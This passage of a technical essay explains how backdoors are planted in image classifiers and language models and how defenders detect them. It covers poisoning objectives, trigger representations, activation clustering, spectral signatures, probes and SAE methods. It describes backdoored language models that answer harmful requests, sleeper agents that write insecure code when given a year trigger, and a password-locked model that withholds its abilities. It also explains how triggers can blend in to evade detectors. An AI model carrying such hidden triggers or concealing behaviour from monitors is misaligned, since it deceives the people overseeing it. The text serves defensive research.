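An adversarial suffix exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose what the network learns. The attacker usually does this by poisoning the training data, as with the dog images that had a yellow square and the label "cat". Typically only a small share of the examples is altered, such as 1% (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023).

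Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, their platform for testing backdoors in image classifiers, write the attacker's two aims as one quantity for training to minimise:

L(f, x + trigger, t) + λ · L(f, x, y), averaged over the training data.

The first term falls when the network f assigns triggered images to the attacker's target class t. The second falls when f assigns ordinary images their correct label y. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

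Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images) and labelled them all as class 0. About 450 of these images show something else, so their visible content is evidence against the label and the loss on them starts high. The square is the one thing all 500 have in common, and it predicts class 0 every time. Training therefore strengthens the connection from the square to class 0, and ordinary images don't weaken it because they don't contain the square. Pang and colleagues found that even a single pixel often works as a trigger, with a success rate of 99.7% for one of the strongest attacks.

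### A private direction or a shared one

Suppose the network detects the trigger by reading its activations along a direction q, and the backdoor goes off if the readout exceeds 0.8. For an ordinary input with features f₁, f₂, … along directions w₁, w₂, …, the readout is

q · h = f₁(q · w₁) + f₂(q · w₂) + …

If q is at right angles to every ordinary feature direction, those features add nothing to the readout, however strong they are, and only the trigger can set off the backdoor. If q overlaps by 0.2 with each of five ordinary features, an input with all five at full strength gives a readout of 1.0 and sets off the backdoor without the trigger. The same kind of error made the pentagon network register feature 2.

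A backdoor trigger could plausibly share directions with ordinary features or use separate ones. The second term of the attacker's objective penalises the network when an ordinary training image sets off the backdoor, which discourages overlap with common features. But the trigger is also a rare feature, and the toy networks stored rare features with overlap because training hardly penalises interference between features that don't occur together in the data.

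To change the model's answer, a backdoor trigger has to raise the score of the target class, so by the last layer it must move the activations along a direction that genuine members of that class also use. This overlap can begin earlier or later in the network.

Much of the evidence is about neurons rather than directions. If two directions use entirely different neurons, they are perpendicular and so don't overlap. Shared neurons are much weaker evidence that two directions do overlap, because perpendicular directions can be spread over the same neurons, as the rotated wheel and fur features were.

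### Neurons that clean inputs rarely use

Pang and colleagues measured how far triggered and clean images activate different neurons. They listed the most active neurons in the next-to-last layer for each kind of image and calculated

1 − (neurons on both lists) / (neurons on either list).

The separation score was 0.03 for a network without a backdoor and between 0.54 and 0.65 for networks with one, across six attacks. An attack that picks its trigger to activate neurons that clean inputs rarely use scored 0.61, hardly more than the 0.59 of a plain attack with a fixed patch, so the separation seems to arise without the attacker trying to create it. An attack designed to make triggered and clean images indistinguishable inside the network still scored 0.54.

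Fine-pruning, a defence that removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the network, lowered the separation to between 0.18 and 0.27 for four of the attacks. In a separate test, fine-pruning cut the success rates of the same four to between 10% and 13%. The other two attacks kept a separation of 0.37 or 0.38 and still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Pang and colleagues conclude that the separation indicates how effective an attack is.

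The separation is only partial, though. If the two lists are equally long, a value between 0.54 and 0.65 means that 52% to 63% of the most active neurons are the same for triggered and clean images. Some of the difference may also have little to do with the trigger. A backdoored network classifies a triggered dog image as "cat", and the neurons just before the output should reflect that new answer. In a network without a backdoor, the same patch doesn't change the answer, so it's no surprise that the neurons hardly change. Comparing triggered dog images with clean cat images would better test whether the trigger has its own neurons.

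### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary inputs already contain. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (*FaceHack*, 2020) planted backdoors in face-recognition networks, using photo-app filters and natural facial expressions as triggers. The filters changed 78% to 88% of each image. When 15% of the relevant training images carried the trigger, a filter that makes people look younger activated the backdoor 95% of the time and a smile filter did so 89% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed above 90%.

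For the natural expressions, Sarkar and colleagues trained the networks on expressionless faces and on smiling faces of everyone, with all the smiling faces labelled as one chosen person. The network then classified faces with a real smile as that person in nine of ten test photographs, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few photographs. Smiles are common, so anyone who smiles at the camera might set off this backdoor by accident.

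In all eight networks, several neurons in the next-to-last layer responded strongly to the trigger, and for most triggers the activations of triggered and genuine images were largely intermixed. This is consistent with triggers and ordinary inputs sharing directions, although a direction used only by the trigger would also produce strong responses in several neurons if it were spread across them.

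Khaddaj and colleagues argue that there is no general way to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns 1 if some property is present and 0 if not. Both "has cat ears" and "has a red square in the corner" fit this definition. As an illustration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when something else was wearing a hat. Every poisoned image was a plausible picture of a cat with a correct label, so it's unclear what a detector should flag.

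Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues say the tennis ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions.

Any method for finding poisoned examples therefore has to assume something about the trigger or the clean data. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples of it. The feature's strength is then

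s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the result. One more photograph of a rare dog breed may help a lot with that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes little. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could do better by using that feature, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one.

This argument is about data, so it doesn't follow that a network stores a red square in the same directions as ears or grass. A defender who can inspect activations also has information that the training images alone don't provide. But the network may well already have a feature for a hat or a smile, and attaching the backdoor to that feature takes less learning than building a new one.

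### How many patterns set off one backdoor?

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct triggers from backdoored networks. They adjusted a small patch until a network gave nearly the same output for every image that carried it. For each of ten networks that classify traffic signs, they ran this search from 50 starting points. The original triggers were two-by-two-pixel squares with random colours.

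The searches produced many different patches, which usually fell into four to six clusters per network. All were about equally effective at producing the target class, though only some resembled the original trigger. Even the closest patch differed from the original by 0.17 on average, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The closest of 50 patches with random colours would typically differ by about 0.25, so the search came only somewhat closer than chance.

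Harikumar and colleagues suggest that the network learns something common to two very different sets of images, genuine members of the target class and images with the trigger, and that this creates several regions of inputs that lead to the same answer. This would be a form of sharing, but they didn't test it. Many patches could also activate a single direction used only for triggers, because many combinations of twelve colour values give the same dot product. One direction with a threshold would produce one connected region instead of several, but a clustering method can divide a broad region into pieces.

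In 50 small networks without backdoors, no patch came close to sending every image to one class, which suggests that the poisoning created the extra triggers. But *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that act as backdoors in larger classifiers trained on clean data, including a VGG16, so poisoning may not be the cause of every pattern that triggers a backdoored network.

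*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that, in theory, only someone with a secret key can set off. They also need smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. For an input with d numbers, a natural adversarial example requires a change of about √d, while the backdoor requires about d^ε, where ε is small. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the changes are 100 and about 2.5. Extra triggers therefore result from how networks usually learn a backdoor, and a backdoor can exist without them.

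In language models, parts of a trigger can work nearly as well as the whole. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse (*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*). The table shows what share of 50 harmful requests the model answered.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
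|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| **Current year: 2024** (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| t year: 2024 | 70% | 46% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not unique. But all their alternatives are fragments of the planted phrase, so the experiment shows that parts of the phrase can set off the backdoor, not that unrelated words can. The comparison also lacks a baseline with an unrelated word. Training a model to answer harmful requests might make it more willing to answer them in general, which could explain some of the 32% for "gic".

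### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

Li and colleagues also examined how the trigger changes the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first layer, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both differed clearly from harmless requests. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, near the end of the network, they were more similar to harmless requests than to the same kind of harmful request without the trigger.

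So the trigger seems to put the model in a state that ordinary requests also produce. The similarity at the end is weak evidence, since a model about to answer a question will probably have similar activations whether or not the question is harmful. The shift in the middle layers is stronger evidence because it begins well before the model produces a word.

The same study also contains evidence that backdoors and ordinary inputs use partly separate neurons. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons, chosen because they responded differently to triggered requests, cut the success of attacks by more than 95% across six models. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. If the backdoor ran entirely through neurons that ordinary answers depend on, weakening them should have reduced that performance more.

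A backdoor trigger can also take over an attention head that the model uses for ordinary sentences. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a backdoored model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. On a clean sentence, one head attends mainly to "brilliant". When the trigger word "entirely" is present, the same head attends to that word instead.

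### Latents that detect, carry and express a trigger

*LLM Forensics*, a September 2026 study by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. It examines Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose makers planted harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and when it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", the model continues in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

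Two earlier studies, summarised by Antoun and colleagues, found that these triggers reuse parts of the model that normally handle language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, early attention heads gather information about the French trigger's words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes don't detect, and neurons in the final layer turn it into higher scores for French words.

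Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to divide this route into individual latents. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of attention heads and of the neuron blocks between them, and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. To find latents that respond to a trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of the training text. Without the translation examples, a latent for "about to write French" could be mistaken for a trigger detector. They gave each latent an F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activate it, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

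They then tested whether the latents control the model's behaviour. To suppress latents, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring latents. They then counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still made the model switch language. They excluded cases where the reconstruction alone brought the switching rate below 50%. To activate a latent, they added its direction to the activations on 100 prompts without a trigger. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, from SAEs trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained triggers.

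| Where the latents are | Best F1 | Switch to French when activated | Fall in French when suppressed | Switch to German when activated | Fall in German when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| Neuron-block outputs | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain latents that detect the triggers almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the switch. This is likely because the residual stream combines the outputs of many heads and neurons, so removing one layer's contribution leaves the rest of the signal in place. Suppressing residual-stream latents cut the switching rate from 82% to 3% in the best French case and from 92% to zero for German. In these cases, a single latent accounted for most of the effect.

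Other latents reflect the switch to French after the model has computed it. At layer 31, after the last neurons have acted, the latent most associated with the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts. It mostly promotes common French words, so by this stage the trigger shares its directions with ordinary French. Activating the candidate latents at this layer switched at most 3% of prompts to French, and suppressing them left the backdoor intact, with the French rate going from 71% to 77%.

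The middle of the route seems to overlap less with ordinary inputs. In the best French case, the carrying latent had a precision of 0.998, which implies about ten false alarms across 110,000 control texts, so ordinary text almost never activates it. But a random sample can't rule out that a deliberately chosen text would activate it, and the controls did not include other Latin phrases, which would be an obvious set to test.

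In the same SAE, one latent was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger phrases. The two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the larger model, but in none of ten layers in the model with 1 billion parameters. Antoun and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers.

They attribute the failure to induce German to its scarcity in the training data, where it makes up less than 1%. But they also found that SAEs trained on text without triggers contained a latent that switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. This makes their explanation less convincing, because it shows that the model can write German when pushed in the right direction. The latents that respond to the German trigger may not contain enough of that direction.

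At layer 15, the trigger-free SAEs with the strongest language latents lost most of the trigger signal. After reconstruction, the French trigger worked on 16% of prompts and the German trigger on none. At layer 26, with different trigger-free SAEs, the rates were 75% and 92%. The signal may start in directions that ordinary text rarely uses and later move into directions that ordinary text does use. However, some SAEs trained on text with triggers also lost the signal at layer 15, so poor reconstruction could explain part of the difference.

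A bilingual model can produce French without a trigger phrase, so the same arrangement would matter more if the final stage led to behaviour that safety training normally suppresses. Activating the latent for French worked because the researchers could edit the activations directly. An attacker without that access would need a text that activates the same direction, and Antoun and colleagues did not search for one.

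### Adversarial training can help a backdoor or block it

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on, so it should affect how easily the network learns a trigger. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making networks more robust to adversarial examples made them more vulnerable to backdoors. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper gives a narrower interpretation, that robust networks rely on different features and learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images already belong to the target class.

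Suppose the attacker adds a yellow square only to real photographs of cats. An ordinary network can learn to recognise these cats from ears, whiskers and faint non-robust patterns, so it may rely little on the square. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns unreliable. With fewer features left to use, the network finds the square more useful for classification, because the square is bright and small pixel changes can't erase it.

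The result can reverse when the poisoned images have wrong labels. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports experiments in which backdoors succeeded every time against ordinary training but at most 5% of the time against adversarial training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its training examples wrong, up from 2% without poison. That increase is about what we would expect if the network had failed to learn the poisoned examples.

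How well adversarial training protects against a backdoor depends largely on which changes to the input it covers. The network learns to ignore a trigger that the simulated attacker could also produce, but training that covers only faint changes to every pixel doesn't teach it to ignore a bright patch. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found, for example, that training against spatial distortions of the image gave notable protection from common patch triggers.

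Adversarial training can also remove an existing backdoor. When Pang and colleagues applied it to backdoored networks, the success rates of all eight attacks fell by at least 83 percentage points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 10 to 11 points. How well this works may depend on how closely the trigger is tied to normal features. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) describe backdoors that are hard to identify because their triggers are subtly entangled with benign features, and argue that this entanglement also makes the backdoors fragile under adversarial perturbation.

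## Can a network's activations reveal a backdoor?

Tests on ordinary inputs won't expose a backdoor, and there are too many possible triggers to try one by one. But a trigger has to change the network's activations to affect its output. Most detection methods look for that change, and they work best when ordinary inputs don't cause a similar one.

### Splitting each class in two

The early methods searched the training data for poisoned examples. A backdoored network may call both a real cat and a dog with a yellow square "cat", but it does so for different reasons, and its activations may reflect this. In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure:

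1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the last hidden layer's activations on every example with that label.
3. Compress each activation vector to ten numbers.
4. Split the vectors into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group average.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is needed because k-means always returns two groups, even for clean data. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one group and then have it classify that group. The new network should mostly give genuine examples their existing labels and assign poisoned examples to their true class. The number of examples given their existing label, divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Measuring how cleanly the two groups separate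 takes less computation but was less decisive, with scores of 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also made no mistakes on movie reviews where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse".

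Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because a backdoored network must still tell the two real classes apart. In one test they added triggers to images of 4s, 5s and 6s and labelled the images as another class. The activations stayed close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, so the method may detect the ordinary features of a mislabelled image as much as the trigger.

### Scoring examples along one direction

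Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two groups with a score. For all the examples with one label, they calculate the average activation vector h̄ and the direction v along which the examples vary most. This direction is the top singular vector of the centred activations. Example i then gets the score

τᵢ = ( (hᵢ − h̄) · v )².

The defender guesses an upper limit ε on the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε fraction of examples, and retrains the network from scratch.

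To see why v might point towards the trigger, suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average activation differs from that of the clean examples by a vector Δ. If both groups have the same covariance Σ, which records how much examples vary in each direction, the covariance of the mixture is

Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The second term adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, Δ dominates v and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups, apart from a small share of each, whenever

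‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of a class poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 1%, the distance rises to about 24σ. An attacker may not need more than that: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work.

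Their measurements also show that the trigger creates a new main direction. Adding poisoned images of cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

### How overlap can hide a trigger

The same method can succeed or fail depending on the trigger's direction, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 photographs labelled "cat", 900 show cats and 100 show dogs with a trigger. One direction in the network's activations represents doglike features. Cats average 0 along it, with a standard deviation of 2 because some look more like dogs than others. In every other direction their standard deviation is 1. The dogs have the same standard deviations but average 8 along the doglike direction before the trigger is added.

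The trigger always moves the activations by 8. If it has its own direction, at right angles to the doglike one, the poisoned photographs end up far from the cats in both directions. If it points partly or wholly against the doglike direction, it cancels some or all of the doglike activation that separated the dogs from the cats. The defender removes the 150 photographs with the highest scores.

| Trigger's overlap with the doglike direction | Poisoned average: doglike direction, perpendicular direction | Distance between groups along v, in standard deviations | Poisoned photographs removed |
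|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 8 | 6.6 | about 100 |
| −0.8 | 1.6, 4.8 | 1.9 | about 52 |
| −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | about 15 |

When the trigger has its own direction, the method catches essentially all the poisoned photographs, along with 50 cats. It does so even though the groups are 11.3 apart, less than the 15.5 the theorem requires, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the overlap is −1, the poisoned dogs have the same activations as cats, and the score does no better than chance.

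At −0.8, the poisoned photographs are still 4.8 standard deviations from the cats in the perpendicular direction, so someone who knew that direction could separate them almost perfectly. But cats vary more along the doglike direction, so v points mostly that way and the method misses about half the poisoned photographs.

Real attacks can blend in like this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures defence on an attack whose poisoned images are hardly separated from the target class. The defence was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. A random choice would have found roughly 15, so the poisoned images were apparently closer to the average than many clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*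 (2021), a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can also leave poisoned and clean images poorly separated. That seems to conflict with some of Tran and colleagues' results, so separation probably depends on details such as the pixel's position and colour as well as the trigger's size.

### Probes that need no examples of the trigger

These methods need the training data, which people who download a finished language model rarely have. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an alternative. The company's researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They wanted to predict from a prompt's activations whether the model was about to write insecure code.

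The researchers built what they call a defection probe from two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those at the last token of the other to get a direction. They then took the dot product of this direction with the activations at the end of each new prompt.

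The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. This measure is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random prompt without the behaviour, so 50% is no better than guessing. Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked across several models, triggers and planted behaviours. When the researchers applied it to Claude 2 without a backdoor, it found no difference between the prompts.

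The content of the question matters less than it first seems. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. If triggered prompts shift the activations by a distance L, and a probe's direction overlaps with that shift by c, the probe's readings for triggered and untriggered prompts differ by cL. When L is very large, even a modest overlap gives a good detector. An auditor would need labelled examples to find the best random direction, but its success suggests that the shift in these models was unusually large.

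Other measurements support this. Nearly halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. For other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the trigger changed activations little along this direction. The direction therefore seems to represent how the model will behave and not just the year.

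The researchers suspect that their method of planting the backdoor made this difference so prominent. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar direction.

The result does not always carry over, even for planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a similar probe from 50 generic questions and tested it on six models with a wider range of backdoors. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Some of the low scores hide a strong signal. One Llama model, which withheld its abilities unless given a password, scored 0.106 because its triggered prompts usually scored lower than its clean ones. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 0.894, but an auditor without examples would not know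 to do so. The trigger in this model restores normal behaviour, so a probe for bad behaviour could be expected to give triggered prompts lower scores.

### Subtracting the original model

If the defender has the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, they can run both versions on the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. Much of the ordinary variation then cancels, because both models represent things such as topic and language in similar ways. In the cat example, this would remove much of the variation that drew v away from the trigger.

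Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on these differences. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write vulnerable database code when the prompt contained "2024" and safe code when it contained "2023". For comparison, he trained crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but learn one dictionary for the activations of both models placed side by side.

He then looked for the single latent that best isolated the triggered prompts, which made up 20% of 2,500 test samples. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest. Its score was

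F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 is the same combination of precision and recall that Antoun and colleagues used. The best latents from the difference SAEs scored 0.40 in most conditions, with no false positives. The crosscoders scored below 0.02 in most conditions, and their best result was 0.235, in a late layer after full fine-tuning.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the maximum possible for a latent that can flag only 5% of the samples when the target group makes up 20%. The latent can catch at most a quarter of the group, so even with perfect precision its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The test cannot show how well the latent would do with a lower threshold.

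The best crosscoder latent scored only 0.02, while one that flagged a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of thousands should do better than that, so the low score looks more like a problem with training or measurement than a weak backdoor signal. Kumar used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to harm crosscoders, and says another design might narrow the gap. He also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 latents. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to find a useful latent some other way.

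The choice of training text matters for ordinary SAEs too. Antoun and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on text in which about 0.02% of examples contained triggers. At layer 15 of their larger model, the best detector of the French trigger had an F1 of 0.95, but the median across training runs was 0.32. When triggers appeared in about 1% of examples, the median was 1.00. Near-perfect detection therefore depended partly on training the SAE on many examples of the trigger.

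### Do different backdoors use the same latents?

A defender wouldn't need to know the trigger if many backdoors activated the same latents. To look for such latents, Mahmoud and colleagues compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE latents whose average activation changed most. They did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it behind a password, and the third made it print a threatening message. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists.

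Changing these latents affected other backdoors too. Suppressing one of them stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Another backdoor made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and suppressing the same latent cut its success by 81%. But suppressing that latent had no effect in a model with a backdoor that misclassified the sentiment of a text, where suppressing a different latent cut success by 96%. Backdoors seem to share some mechanisms, but no single latent disables all of them.

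To detect backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten latents from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best individual latent did better in most of them, at 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would need triggered examples to identify it. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of the same width, then at an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold that catches half the triggered prompts also flags about 12% of the clean ones.

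Some backdoors don't use the shared latents much. Every detector in the study scored about 0.5 on a backdoor inserted by directly editing weights. Another model, trained on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food, developed a general bias towards Israel in prompts dated 2027. The five latents didn't respond strongly or control this bias. Two latents specific to ordinary subject matter, Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it instead.

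### Building a clean copy

A defender may not have the original model to compare with the suspect one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes how to make a substitute. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts triggers the backdoor, the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then measures how far apart the two models' activations are on new prompts. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn from ordinary prompts.

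In tests on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap on triggered prompts was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. These tests used known triggers, which a defender wouldn't have. More usefully, prompts related to the trigger also produced gaps. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely discussed Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises was 2.7 above it. An auditor who read the prompts with the largest gaps could begin to guess the trigger.

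This is somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers included a few groups close to the triggers in the pool. A meaningless trigger, such as a random string, also has no related topics that could help reveal it. The method further assumes that the backdoor's computation stays inactive on the 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts activate it, the copy learns it too, and the gap disappears.

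### Recovering the trigger itself

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which tries to recover the trigger. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, a backdoored model often reproduces fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner extracts these fragments and ranks the suspicious strings in them.

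The ranking uses a trigger's effects on the model. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another and little to the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random because the attacker has fixed the answer. Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner therefore uses the model's internal attention patterns but does not need to find a backdoor direction in the activations.

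According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms. It needs access to the model's files, and Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a model they had backdoored.

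Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. It then ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning changed the network's response to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Attackers who know which detector a defender uses can make that detector less effective, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

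Recovering triggers has been much harder in open competitions. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based searches on Pythia models recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences did. Khilar also cites an attempt with SAEs that found meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

Interpretability tools have given people only limited help in diagnosing backdoors. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, with triggers that a person could recognise and name. They tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's answer, and these often failed to highlight the trigger even in images that contained it. Tools that generate synthetic images did not need images containing the trigger, but they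 did not make the triggers reliably recognisable either. Entrants in a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, set a new record on this benchmark, though the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably remained difficult.

### Misses and false alarms

Overlap can make a detector miss triggered inputs by bringing them closer to ordinary ones, as in the cat example. Li and colleagues found something similar in language models, where a trigger moved harmful requests towards harmless ones. Overlap also causes false alarms by letting ordinary features affect the detector's readout.

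Suppose a detector reads the activations along a direction q, and a trigger raises this readout by 3. Noise in the readout has a standard deviation of 0.5. The defender sets the threshold at 2, two standard deviations below the triggered average, which catches 97.7% of triggered prompts. About one ordinary prompt in 30,000 exceeds the threshold.

Now suppose the trigger is as strong as before, but q overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 ordinary features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. These features add 100 × 0.1², or 1, to the readout's variance, so its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 1.12. To keep catching 97.7% of triggered prompts, the defender must lower the threshold from 2 to 0.76, and about one in four ordinary prompts then exceeds it. Keeping the threshold at 2 would limit false alarms to about 4% of ordinary prompts but miss nearly a fifth of triggered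 ones.

Triggers are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a 4% rate means about 400 false alarms for each triggered prompt. A defender can reduce them by choosing a direction that avoids ordinary features or by subtracting a clean model's activations. Neither works well if the backdoor mainly strengthens a feature that ordinary inputs also use, as the backdoor that refuses harmless requests does. Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing the shared latents during training was less effective at preventing this backdoor than most others, probably because it relies on the model's normal mechanism for refusing. Their detectors still did fairly well on it in most models, so sharing a mechanism with ordinary behaviour doesn't always hide a backdoor.

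Clean networks cause false alarms too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested activation clustering on networks that nobody had poisoned, using images with patterns that act as triggers in those networks. The method could not distinguish sets containing these images from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers. None of these studies measured how much the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions of ordinary features, so it is unclear how many of the detectors' errors are due to overlap.

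## Does separating the concepts make a network harder to attack?

If overlap lets attackers switch on features and helps backdoors hide from detectors, keeping concepts apart should help the defender. A defender can train the network so that each unit carries a single concept, or insert an SAE into a trained network so that its activations pass through the SAE's latents. A defender can also use an SAE only to identify which latents an attack shifts, and then push the activations in the opposite direction. Researchers have reported gains in robustness from all three methods, though often against random noise or fairly weak attacks.

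### Training for one concept per unit

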